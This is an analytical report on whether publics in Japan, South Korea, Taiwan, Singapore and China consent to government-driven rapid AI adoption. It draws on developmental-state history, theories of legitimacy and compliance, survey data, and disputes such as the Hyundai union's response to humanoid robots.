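# Public consent to rapid AI adoption when governments say there is no alternative: lessons from East Asia's developmental states

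## East Asia's developmental states and their AI programmes

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore reached rich-country incomes within about two generations of the Second World War. Their governments picked the industries they wanted and pushed firms to build them, and political scientists call such governments developmental states. All four now run national programmes to spread artificial intelligence through their economies, as does China, though scholars dispute whether it is a developmental state. Ministers now describe fast adoption much as earlier ministers described steel and exports, as something the country has to do to keep its place in the world.

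### What a developmental state is

The phrase comes from Chalmers Johnson, an American political scientist who studied Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, MITI for short. Johnson (1982), in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, followed Japanese industrial policy from 1925 to 1975. He did not ask whether the state intervenes in the economy, because every state does. He asked how it intervenes and what for. The United States was in his terms "market-rational": officials there looked after the rules of competition and had no opinion about which industries the country should have. Japan was "plan-rational". Its officials did have an opinion, and they worked on private, profit-seeking firms until the firms acted on it. (The private firms matter to the definition. In the Soviet Union, Johnson thought, planning and state ownership had become ends in themselves, whether or not they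 produced anything useful.)

In the first postwar decades, a company needed MITI's approval to obtain foreign currency or foreign technology. The ministry could also arrange cheap loans, tax breaks, protection from imports and permission to form a cartel. These powers did not always work as intended. In petrochemicals, the ministry set a high minimum plant size to limit the number of firms, but firm after firm built plants of that size. Johnson himself cautioned that the state was not always predominant.

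In the book, Johnson cited two Japanese scholars, Isomura and Kuronuma, who thought that postwar Japan had an administration "for the sake of the citizenry" but not one in which citizens took part. By that description, officials could serve the public well for decades without seeking its consent.

Later scholars applied the idea to other countries, Alice Amsden to South Korea and the political economist Robert Wade to Taiwan. Peter Evans coined the phrase "embedded autonomy" for officials who are close enough to business to know what is happening in the factories but strong enough to discipline the owners. In *Escaping the periphery*, Wade (2018) thinks other governments usually left out this discipline. Many countries protected infant industries, but the East Asian ones normally attached a condition, such as closing the price and quality gap with imports by a fixed date. Wade also describes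 an agreement among ruling elites to keep unions weak and to hold down consumption by city workers and farmers so that more money went into investment.

Economists have disputed much of this. In *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) the World Bank credited low inflation, schooling and openness to trade, and concluded that policies favouring particular industries "generally did not work". Wade answers that the Bank underrated industrial policy, as well as the American aid and market access that came with the Cold War. But he concedes that there is "no knock-out evidence" on what the interventions achieved, because nobody can cleanly separate the causes. So a government that asks for trust over AI on the grounds that its predecessors steered the country to prosperity is relying on an unsettled causal claim.

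Scholars also disagree about whether the developmental state still exists. Iain Pirie argued in 2017 that it had ended. Wade thinks it has evolved, and that governments have given up most of the old instruments, such as directing bank credit, but still set a national industrial mission. Haggard's *Developmental States* (2018), a sympathetic but critical survey, likewise ends by describing a revival of the idea. The AI programmes of 2026 support Wade's reading, since each has a named mission, chosen sectors and public funding.

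### Four countries and a disputed fifth

Wade traces the shared outlook of these elites to fear. After an American fleet forced Japan open in 1853, one Japanese leader said the country had to take the initiative or "we will be dominated". A century later the threat came from communist neighbours, and the rulers of South Korea and Taiwan used it to justify both rapid industrialisation and dictatorship. The claim that the country has no alternative is therefore older than any of the technologies governments have used it to promote.

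| | Fast growth | Main industrial drives | Who governed | Competitive elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mid-1950s to 1973 | Steel, ships and petrochemicals, then cars, electronics and chips | Liberal Democratic Party, in nearly every government since 1955 | From 1946 |
| South Korea | 1962 to 1991 | Light exports in the 1960s; steel, ships, machinery and chemicals from 1973; memory chips from the 1980s | Park Chung-hee (1961–79), then Chun Doo-hwan (1980–88), both generals | Direct presidential vote from December 1987 |
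| Taiwan | 1962 to 1994 | Light exports; steel, ships and petrochemicals in the 1970s; chips from the 1980s | Kuomintang, under martial law until 1987 | Whole legislature from 1992, president from 1996 |
| Singapore | 1965 to the mid-1990s | Shipyards, oil refining and electronics; automation and higher skills from 1979 | People's Action Party since 1959 | Regular since 1959, but the ruling party has never lost |

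The Korean and Taiwanese growth dates come from Wade and mark unbroken runs of trend growth of 6 per cent or more. Because they describe a trend, the runs can include years such as 1980, when Korea's economy shrank.

Japan is the only case where people could vote the government out throughout the period of fast growth, and they almost never did. This may have reflected agreement or the lack of a credible opposition. Johnson's account suggests that the reason hardly mattered, because the permanent bureaucracy drafted nearly all the laws and controlled the budget.

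South Korea's developmental state was the harshest. Soon after his 1961 coup, Park Chung-hee arrested leading businessmen and, by Wade's account, threatened them with jail unless they went to the United States and came back with export orders. His government then steered credit to the chaebol, the family-owned conglomerates that still dominate the economy. Competitive elections came only after the mass protests of June 1987.

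The Kuomintang, the Nationalist party that had lost the Chinese civil war, arrived in Taiwan in 1949 with one to two million followers and ruled a population that saw the newcomers as foreign. The government made firms form an association in any industry with more than five of them, and the government or the party chose the association's secretary. TSMC, now the world's largest contract chipmaker, grew out of a state laboratory in 1987.

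Singapore's leaders feared that local capitalists might capture the state, so they relied on foreign multinationals and state-owned companies instead. Average income rose from about 15 per cent of the American level in 1965 to nearly 70 per cent by the mid-1990s. The government kept wages well below productivity and made people save. In return it gave them substantial, visible benefits, above all housing. By the mid-1970s half the population lived in public flats. The People's Action Party won 87 of 97 seats in the election of May 2025.

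China resembles the region's developmental states in its growth and in the way officials choose sectors and push firms into them. If the statistics are sound, by 2010 it had sustained growth above 6 per cent for 33 years, breaking Taiwan's record. Objections to grouping it with these states concern structure. The Chinese state still owns the big banks and much of heavy industry, whereas Johnson's model had private firms. China also industrialised at first without the American aid and market that Wade considers decisive for Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Its provinces and cities compete with one another to run industrial policy, which leaves less for a single pilot ministry to do. Seung-wook Baek asked in the title of a 2005 article whether China follows "the East Asian Development Model". For consent, these differences matter less than the fact that Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party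 out or legally form independent unions.

### What the five governments are doing about AI

Japan's parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) gives two reasons for the act on its page *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many of its people are anxious about the risks. The act calls for a basic plan, which the government first adopted in December 2025. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government began revising the plan about six months later because the technology had moved so fast.

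The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters, the body in charge. The Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸), in *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), published her remarks of 10 July, when the headquarters settled the draft of the second plan. The plan's slogan is "Japan AX", short for AI transformation, which she said Japan *must* carry out across the whole of society, beginning with the government's own offices. Its priorities include robotics, defence and work affected by labour shortages. In October the government added a council under the chief cabinet secretary. Its first task, according to the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸) in *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), is to have ministers describe by the end of the year what administration, industry and daily life will look like in 2030. The government therefore made the commitment before describing what people are committing to.

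Japan's cabinet expects about 370 trillion yen of investment in strategic industries by fiscal 2040, according to News On Japan's *Japan Sets Investment Strategy*, but that figure combines public and private money and covers much besides AI. The firmer commitment is up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years for a Japanese AI model, which a consortium under the technology investor SoftBank will build. Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026) puts the first payment at 387.3 billion yen and notes that later payments depend on progress, which continues the older practice of tying support to performance. Japan also aims to have 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The government has since added national security to its reasons. It will write into its security documents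 the aim of ranking third in AI and making Japan indispensable to other countries, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

South Korea's framework law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. The science ministry administers it, and a National AI Strategy Committee under President Lee Jae-myung sets direction. Lee has compared the coming of AI and robots to a giant cart that nobody can dodge. On 2 November he asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) in 2027 for semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI" (AI that runs robots and other machines), nearly double the 2026 figure. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) lists a further 4.7 trillion won for a Korean AI model. The government's stated reasons include a fear that a shrinking workforce and stagnant productivity will lock in low growth,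 according to *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026).

Chip exports have filled South Korea's treasury, but Lee told parliament that the gains were going to a few regions, classes and companies. This was an unusual admission, since earlier Korean governments generally promised that growth would spread by itself. Lee wants to move from "growth for the few" to "growth for all" through a 162.3 trillion won Future Response Fund, which is to pay for growth industries, young people, education and the regions, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026).

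Singapore has relied on strategies and voluntary guidelines and, unlike South Korea, has no general AI law. Its second National AI Strategy dates from December 2023, and early in 2026 the government set aside more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030 and announced a National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, has argued that being an open economy is no longer enough for Singapore and that it must be a relevant one. The same speech centred on jobs, and CNA's *‘Support must begin before workers are affected’* (2026) quotes his promise in its headline.

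Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025 and made the National Science and Technology Council responsible for it. The cabinet also plans ten AI infrastructure projects, a deliberate reference to the ten construction projects of the 1970s, and aims for them to generate output worth NT$15 trillion by 2040. President Lai Ching-te justifies this by saying that an island that depends on making chips must also become an "AI island".

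China has no single AI statute. Its cabinet, the State Council, issued an "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates the plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Officials justify the plan as a source of "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth through technology. A state-backed AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan also started in 2025.

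### The union federations

Three national union federations appear throughout the South Korean and Singaporean cases, representing people who would work alongside the machines under these plans. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU) began in 1946 as an anti-communist body and was the only national federation the law allowed under military rule. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU) grew out of the independent unions that formed after 1987. It was founded in 1995 and won legal recognition in 1999. It is more willing than the FKTU to strike and more wary of signing agreements with the government. Its members include the workers at Hyundai Motor. Each federation has more than a million members.

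Singapore's National Trades Union Congress (NTUC) was formed in 1961, when the labour movement and the People's Action Party both split, and it sided with the party. The two have worked together ever since, and several NTUC leaders have served in the cabinet while leading the organisation. The NTUC rarely opposes the government in public. Its defenders say it gets more for workers in private, while its critics doubt that it could refuse the government if it wanted to.

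The remaining question is what it takes for people to consent to a change that their government says they cannot refuse. This report first defines consent, since a quiet workforce may agree or may simply see no point in objecting. It then examines whether the claim of necessity is true, because people who believe a false one have consented only in a weak sense. Next it covers what governments offered in exchange: growth, job guarantees, money for displaced workers and for the places that host the plants, retraining, a role in bargaining, and a say before the decision. Last, it considers whether the record applies to AI, which depends on which of those offers governments kept.

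## What counts as consent, and how it differs from silence

On 17 September 2026 Jasmin Lau, Singapore's senior minister of state for digital development and information, warned employers not to take "a quiet workforce for an agreeable workforce", according to CNA's *Companies should be more transparent with workers about AI plans* (2026). Her warning is slightly at odds with her government's position. In May she had told Parliament that Singapore could not slow the development of AI (*Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau for Parliamentary Motion*, 2026). In July she said she understood why many people felt anxious and asked them to be patient, according to AsiaOne's *'Give us some patience'* (2026). Singapore may be unable to slow AI, and workers' silence may still not amount to agreement. If so, calm offices and rising adoption figures cannot settle whether Singaporeans agree to what is happening to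 their jobs.

### Consent, acquiescence, legitimacy and trust

In this report, people consent to a change when they understand it, could refuse it without punishment, and agree to it. They acquiesce when they go along with it without agreeing, because refusing would harm them or achieve nothing, or because no one has organised resistance. Suppose a bank tells its clerks that an AI system will draft every letter to customers from January. Hana has read the plan, knows she could move to another team on the same pay, and decides to stay, so she consents. Her colleague Min dislikes the plan, but he has a mortgage and thinks a complaint would achieve nothing, so he acquiesces. Their manager would see both of them using the system and couldn't tell from that alone who had consented.

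Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that those in power have the right to decide, even when a decision goes against the public's wishes. A clerk may think the bank's plan is foolish and still accept that the board had the right to adopt it. Trust is closer to a prediction. A clerk who trusts the bank expects it to keep its promise that nobody will lose a job. She can trust the bank completely and still not want the system, or agree to the system but want the promise in writing because she has so little trust in the bank.

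People must understand a change to consent to it, so an employer that keeps its AI plans private cannot obtain its staff's consent, however content they look.

By this definition nobody can consent to AI as such, since no clerk or welder can choose a world without it. But people mostly meet AI as a particular tool, data centre or timetable, and somebody chose the terms of each. Lau made the same distinction in May, when she said the government could not control the pace of development but promised "a fair deal for workers" in how companies design jobs, train people and share gains. People can accept or refuse such terms. The argument from necessity becomes a problem for consent when it is applied to the terms as well as the technology, so that layoffs and the speed of adoption also seem unavoidable.

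### Acts that express consent

Many social scientists have followed the German sociologist Max Weber in calling power legitimate when the people under it believe it to be so. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, thought that this had been close to a disaster for the subject. If legitimacy is only a belief, then a government can manufacture it with good publicity, and the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham's alternative has three conditions, which power can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

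1. The powerful acquired their position, and use it, according to established rules.
2. Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules.
3. The ruled have done something that expresses consent.

Power can fall short on each count separately. Park Chung-hee's coup in South Korea broke the rules outright, which Beetham would call illegitimacy. A "legitimacy deficit" can develop without anyone changing their mind. Beetham's example is the British electoral system, which produced parliaments that reflected the vote less and less while the country still believed in representation. South Korea may face a similar deficit, since President Lee has admitted that chip profits are going to a few regions and companies. Koreans may value growth as much as ever and still find that it no longer justifies what the government does in its name. When people withdraw their consent, by anything from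 non-cooperation to open revolt, Beetham calls it "delegitimation".

Beetham's third condition requires public acts that a society recognises as expressing consent, such as voting, swearing an oath, signing a contract or negotiating an agreement. Obedience does not count, since force can produce it, and he calls the idea that people consent if they are not protesting "quite inadequate". Motive matters less, because someone who signs an employment contract purely for the money has still made a promise that the employer can point to.

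Beetham's notion of consent is looser than the definition above because he counts acts that involved no real choice. Medieval vassals did not choose their lord, but their oaths bound them. He is asking what creates obligations in a given society, whereas the question about AI is whether people agreed, so the definition used here has to include the freedom to refuse. Beetham recognizes the difficulty. A worker can choose between employers but can hardly choose to have none, so the choice is limited from the start.

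In Beetham's account, people who negotiate the terms of a change they did not choose still give a form of consent, even though they had no say over who would be in charge. A union facing AI is in roughly this position. Beetham also argues that people who agree to terms in practice confirm the arrangement behind them, and that collective bargaining strengthens an employer's legitimacy far more than any individual contract does. A union that wins retraining in return for accepting an AI system has therefore also endorsed the system, which helps to explain why more militant federations hesitate to sign.

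Beetham also separates consent by contract from consent by mobilisation, in which people show support by enthusiastically taking part in a regime's projects. Mobilisation does not commit people to future support, so they have to keep showing it, and it loses its value once they take part only to further their careers. If agencies and firms under China's AI Plus plan reach 70 per cent adoption because their superiors set that target, the figure measures obedience at least as much as enthusiasm.

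### Why people go on complying

Beetham explains what gives people a duty to cooperate. The American political scientist Margaret Levi has studied when they actually do, focusing on taxes and military service, the hardest demands a state can make. No government can watch everybody, so the most productive tax systems she studied relied on "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people are willing to pay but the state can punish those who don't. In her *Johan Skytte Prize Speech* (2019) she gave three conditions for it. People must be confident that the government will and can deliver what it promised. The system must be fair by the standards of the day. And the government must be able to find and punish those who dodge, because nobody wants to be the only one paying.

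Conscription gave Levi a cleaner test, since men who refuse to enlist are easier to count than hidden income. During the world wars, young men in Ontario volunteered in large numbers and then supported the draft, while in Quebec few volunteered and many resisted. The country and the enemy were the same, but French-speaking Canadians believed that Ottawa had repeatedly broken the terms on which they had joined the federation, including a promise of proper bilingual schools elsewhere in Canada. Cost and benefit alone would not predict this difference. *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (Levi 1998) points out that no benefit of a war could exceed the cost of dying in it. Levi argues instead that consent is contingent. People give it when they think the government and their fellow citizens are behaving fairly, and they can take it back. *The Contingencies of Consent* (Levi 1997) adds that even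 willing people become less willing when they discover that others are shirking.

With AI, the likely shirkers are companies. A worker who retrains and cooperates while a rival firm takes the same subsidy and dismisses half its staff is like an honest taxpayer in a country of evaders. Lau's "fair deal" implies that the government would do something about such firms, and Levi's third condition suggests that whether everyone else is willing to cooperate depends partly on whether it does.

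Applying Levi's work to East Asia requires care for two reasons. First, her conscription study covers Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and France, where dissenters had courts, parties and newspapers. Second, she distinguishes trustworthy government from legitimate government. A trustworthy government keeps its promises and enforces rules fairly, and she accepts that authoritarian governments can do this. A legitimate government also rests on widely accepted justifications for how it gained power and how it uses that power. People may therefore comply with a competent dictatorship for good reasons and still not accept its right to rule.

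### Government for the people and by the people

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divides the justifications into two kinds. Output-oriented legitimacy rests on results, meaning that the government serves people's interests. Input-oriented legitimacy rests on participation, meaning that the government does what people have said they want through some fair procedure. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (Scharpf, 2014) restates this distinction with Abraham Lincoln's phrases, government "for the people" and "by the people". The old description of Japan's postwar administration as working "for the sake of the citizenry" without the citizenry taking part closely fits this definition of output legitimacy. The developmental states relied mainly on performance legitimacy, the version based on growth.

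Participation does not remove disagreement. Scharpf (1998) notes that once "the people" includes groups whose interests conflict, a government relying on public input has to choose between the widest possible agreement and the wishes of a majority. A national majority may well favour rapid AI adoption that does the most harm to call-centre staff and translators, who are too few to outvote it. A government relying on results is also vulnerable, because good results can stop. Average trust in the European Union fell from 57 per cent in September 2007 to 33 per cent at the end of 2012, as the financial crisis spread.

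In a later German-language essay, Scharpf acknowledges that colleagues accused him of falsifying democracy by treating output as equal to input, and answers that he would now give output priority. He argues that people need government to solve problems that individuals, voluntary cooperation and markets cannot. The political scientist Vivien Schmidt instead added a third category, "throughput", which covers the quality of the process between demand and result, including whether officials deal openly with the people affected. Lau's plea for transparency from employers belongs in this category, because it would let workers see what was coming without giving them a veto or guaranteeing an outcome.

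Scharpf's preference for output legitimacy is easier to defend when a government has results to show. The harms and benefits of AI are still mostly forecasts, so a minister who asks for trust based on results is relying on the government's record in steel and semiconductors. Scharpf (2014) also treats legitimacy as relational, meaning that how much a government needs depends on what it is asking and of whom. An AI plan that leaves most people no worse off needs very little legitimacy with them, but a great deal with someone about to lose a career.

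### Four quiet populations

Singapore has had almost no strikes for four decades. After a strike in January 1986 at Hydril, an American oilfield-equipment maker, the next was in November 2012, when 171 bus drivers from China refused to work. The courts jailed five of them, and the government sent 29 home. Striking is legal in Singapore, but transport workers must give notice, and the drivers had not. The unions that might organise a legal strike work closely with the ruling party. Desmond Tan, for example, was both a deputy head of the National Trades Union Congress and a member of parliament when he gave his *Speech on Motion on 'An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition'* (2026). The absence of strikes is therefore poor evidence that Singaporean workers are happy, though it doesn't prove that they are unhappy.

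Japan is a good comparison because it is nearly as quiet as Singapore, and people there risk much less by refusing. It had more than 5,000 strikes of half a day or longer in 1974 and 33 in 2022. Private-sector workers can strike legally, so Japanese calm is better evidence of agreement than Singaporean calm. It still isn't conclusive, because only about one employee in six belongs to a union, and workers with no organisation may be free to refuse but have no practical way to do it.

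Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987. Strikes were banned and factories kept running, but this quiet is almost no evidence of consent. What happened afterwards is more informative. On 1 May 1988, less than a year after martial law ended, train drivers took leave together and brought the railways to a halt. Yet in 1996, in the first direct presidential election, the candidate of the party that had imposed martial law won 54 per cent of the vote. Some people had been waiting for a chance to protest and others had supported the government all along, and under martial law an observer could not have told them apart.

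The fourth quiet population is today's workers. In *Opening Address by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at AICon @ BeyondXpo* (October 2025), Rahayu Mahzam said that three in four workers in Singapore regularly used AI tools at work, and that 85 per cent of those users thought the tools had improved the efficiency and quality of their work. She also said that many companies had been encouraging their staff to experiment. There is no reason to doubt that most users find the tools helpful, but they can do so without agreeing to what their employers will do with the hours saved. Workers who were told to use the tools have not agreed to that or to the use itself. One sign of consent would be that a few colleagues had declined and their appraisals had not suffered. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of some 48,000 people in 47 countries, about half of the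 employees feared that they would fall behind if they did not use AI. Many of them, then, already saw refusal as risky, whether or not an employer had threatened anything.

### Hidden opinions and sudden revolt

Some of these people may be engaging in what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which means misrepresenting in public what one wants in private because of what others would do or think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. Their silence keeps the opposition looking weak, so both the government's opponents and its supporters overestimate its strength.

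*Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) shows how this can give way all at once, using an imaginary society of ten people. Each has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he or she will join. One person protests whatever happens. Two wait for 20 per cent, and the others for 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The lone protester makes up only 10 per cent of the population, so nobody joins. But if one of the two who were waiting for 20 per cent has a bad experience at a government office, and her threshold drops to 10, she joins. That makes 20 per cent, which brings in the other, and then 30 per cent, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Before her threshold dropped, the society looked stable, and an outside observer could not have told that a small change in one person's mind would bring out almost everyone.

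South Korea in 1987 fits the pattern. The labour ministry counted 276 labour disputes in 1986 and 3,749 in 1987, the year of the June protests. Wages and hours had not worsened enough in a year to explain the increase, but workers had seen that others would act and that the state would not crush them for it.

A quiet workforce could never prove Kuran's theory wrong, because anyone can read hidden anger into silence. If people hide dissent well, nobody can measure it before a revolt, and afterwards everyone has a motive to claim they always opposed the old order. The theory is therefore a better reason to distrust silence than to predict revolt. Workers are also freer than people living under a dictatorship, and most who dislike an AI tool will grumble, work more slowly or leave. Beetham similarly expected that where legitimacy is weak, people obey but cooperate badly, as in a classroom where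 the teacher spends the lesson keeping order.

### What surveys of 2025 and 2026 show

Anonymous surveys should get closer to private opinion than a manager can. A 2026 study of attitudes to AI in 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos has usually asked people whether products and services using AI make them excited, and separately whether such products make them nervous, so one respondent can say yes to both. In previous rounds it interviewed about 1,000 people online in Japan and about 500 each in South Korea and Singapore, and it warns that its Singapore panel is more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

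"Asia" is also too broad a category. In past rounds Japan has tended to rank near the bottom on nervousness but not near the top on excitement, which may reflect indifference more than support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Ipsos and several other surveys, finds that Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI. That group includes Singapore but not Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or China. Their trust is also ambiguous evidence of support for rapid adoption, because people who trust a government to regulate AI are trusting it to restrain the technology as well as to spread it.

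Wording matters even more in a survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Google in 21 countries. Respondents preferred advances through AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google sells AI, but the larger problem is that setting advances against protection leaves little room for people who want both the advances and protection for workers in those industries, which is roughly what unions ask for. Choosing advances in an online questionnaire also doesn't mean that respondents agreed to give up protection for themselves.

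People often worry about AI and accept it at the same time. The NTUC (2026) describes workers who accept that transformation is necessary but doubt that they can keep up, and in the same speech its leadership backs the government's AI push "wholeheartedly". Opposition has been more open in the United States. Singapore's digital minister, Teo (2026), remarked in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at SCS Tech3 Forum* that technology leaders praising AI at US graduation ceremonies got more boos than applause. The booing doesn't show that Americans object and Singaporeans do not, because a graduate who boos a visiting executive risks very little.

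Surveys seem more useful for studying legitimacy than Beetham allows. He thinks the evidence lies in laws and public acts, not in people's answers about whether they find power legitimate. But if dissent is hidden, an anonymous answer may be the only trace of it, and asking the same question every year can pick up a change of mood before anyone acts on it. Levi objects on more practical grounds that few surveys separate liking a government from judging it trustworthy, and that many people do not act on their convictions, out of fear or because they cannot tell what their neighbours will do. A survey can record that a translator in Seoul feels excited about AI, but it cannot establish whether she could have refused the system her agency bought, or what she will do when the agency halves her rate.

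### Three questions for every promise

An offer that a government made in exchange for cooperation "held" only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

1. **Could people refuse without punishment?** Prison is the obvious punishment, but dismissal, a lost bonus or the closure of the only factory in town can do the same work. A law that permits refusal is not enough if nobody has ever used it safely.

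2. **Did they go on cooperating once the cost arrived?** Support for a robot that has not been installed yet is cheap. The informative moment comes when the line shuts or the transfer order lands, and then strikes, resignations and grudging work are better evidence than opinion polls taken the year before.

3. **Was the promise kept?** This needs a promise definite enough to break, with an amount, a date or a named group of people. An assurance that the government will "support" workers through the transition can never strictly fail, so it cannot count as kept either.

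## The argument that there is no alternative

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor presented its humanoid robot, Atlas, at the CES trade fair. The company said the robots would start work in 2028 at its US plant in Georgia, sorting parts at first and assembling them by 2030. The Korea Times (2026) reported that on 22 January the union at Hyundai's Korean factories warned that "not a single robot" could enter without an agreement between union and management. The warning was credible because the union's members had gone on strike the previous September, for the first time in seven years, before settling with the company.

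President Lee Jae-myung answered a week later. "Once the massive wagon starts rolling, we cannot stop it," he told his aides, according to The Korea Times' *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era*. He compared the union to the workers who broke machines in the age of steam and supposed that its stance was a protest tactic. In The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds*, the Metal Workers' Union, to which the Hyundai union belongs, asked, "Is the role of the state just to let a rolling cart be?" It said that Hyundai's workers had asked for talks under their existing collective agreement and that calling them Luddites distorted what they wanted.

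Lee argued that robots will come, while the union mostly disputed who would decide the conditions. But "not a single robot" is also a demand for a veto, which the union could use to keep the robots out permanently.

### The argument laid out

Lee's cart compresses a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Rivals will adopt the technology whatever we do.
2. A country that adopts it late will lose markets or security.
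3. That loss would be greater than the cost of adopting.
4. The rivalry fixes how fast we have to move and on what terms.
5. So we must adopt quickly.
6. So objecting is pointless.

Ministers usually defend their claims about rivals, lateness and cost, for which they have decent evidence. They seldom defend their claim about the pace and terms of adoption, and without it we can't conclude from the other claims whether a union should object.

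### Rivals, lateness and cost

Rivals will almost certainly adopt ordinary commercial AI. China has published its adoption targets, and carmakers everywhere would like cheaper labour. But predicting that rivals will adopt AI can help cause them to do so. If South Korea speeds up because of what it hears from Japan and China, and they speed up because of South Korea, each government can truthfully tell its citizens that the others are speeding up.

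Critics of the American debate say that something like this has happened with the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it wants to get there before the United States. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the race narrative began as a fiction and has been promoted almost entirely in the West, often by people who stand to profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the story has distorted debate in both China and the United States.

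The objection is weaker against factory robots and office software, where Chinese adoption is public policy. In South Korea the objection takes another form. The International Federation of Robotics counted 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 Korean manufacturing workers in 2023, the highest density in the world, and Hyundai plans to mass-produce up to 30,000 humanoids by 2028. When a Korean president says that nobody can stop the robots, he is talking largely about what Korean companies are doing, and a minister in Japan or Taiwan would see South Korea as the rival.

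British shipbuilding is a good example of what ministers fear from adopting a technology late. British yards launched about half of the world's new tonnage in the late 1940s. They were slow to take up welding and prefabrication, partly because unions and managers fought over who would do which job, and thirty years later their share was about 4 per cent. Japan and then South Korea took the orders. Historians also blame timid owners and poor management, but the case still suggests that adopting late can do harm.

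The developmental states were themselves latecomers. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s and 60s that latecomers have an advantage because they can buy or copy technology that others paid to develop. South Korea's state steelmaker began production in 1973, long after its Japanese competitors. Samsung made its first modern memory chip in 1983, over a decade after the Americans, and by the early 1990s it was the world's largest producer. These cases support adopting technology competently better than they support adopting it first. AI may be different if early leaders pull away from everyone else, but that is a forecast that the history of steel and chips cannot establish.

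Governments also tend to confuse adopting AI late with ranking below other countries. Japan wants to be third in AI, behind the United States and China, and President Lee has promised to make South Korea one of the top three. They cannot both succeed, so if national survival depended on a place in the top three, one of them could not survive.

The argument for hurrying is stronger in defence. A country can't catch up on drones after a war has started, and South Korea has a hostile neighbour and fewer and fewer young men to conscript. That is a reason to adopt military AI quickly, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a bank should replace its call centre with AI this year.

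The case for the comparison of costs is also strong. Exports are worth more than 40 per cent of South Korea's GDP, and a carmaker that loses its markets dismisses everyone, including the people whom robots would never have replaced. But companies in a race may spend more than the technology is worth to society. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. Each firm invests to take share from the others, and part of that spending produces no gain for society. The paper compares the boom to the canal and railway manias and the dotcom bubble.

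The deeper problem is that the comparison adds up costs and gains across a whole country. It resembles what economists call the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. So South Korea could lose more by refusing Atlas than by adopting it, while a 45-year-old on the assembly line loses more if the country adopts it. Lee himself said, in the same remarks as the cart, that he expects the owners of the means of production to accumulate immense wealth while most people struggle to find jobs.

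### Who sets the pace and the terms

Suppose that the claims about rivals, lateness and cost are all true, and that a plant has to cut its yearly costs by 60 billion won to match a foreign competitor. Robots would save it 100 billion. The competitor's prices determine the 60 billion, but the company can choose how to use the other 40 billion. It could keep the displaced workers on until they retire, shorten the working week, cut the price of its cars or pay its shareholders, and the plant would survive in every case. If the robots save only 60 billion, the company has nothing left over, but the government could still pay for a guarantee out of taxes.

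But rivals have a surplus too, and if they spend it on lower prices, the 40 billion will shrink every year. Companies can also move production abroad. On the day of Lee's remarks, the Hyundai union predicted that the company would shift work to foreign plants where it was free to use robots. A week earlier, the union had pointed out that Hyundai plans to raise its Georgia plant's capacity from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028. If the union is right, it faces the constraint Lee described, since the harder it bargains in Ulsan (Hyundai's main Korean site), the more reason Hyundai has to build cars in Georgia instead.

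Governments face similar pressure when they write rules, because a rival that relaxes its rules gives them some reason to relax their own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the idea of a security race has shaped Chinese regulation. It cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient rules may give its firms a short-term edge over American and European ones.

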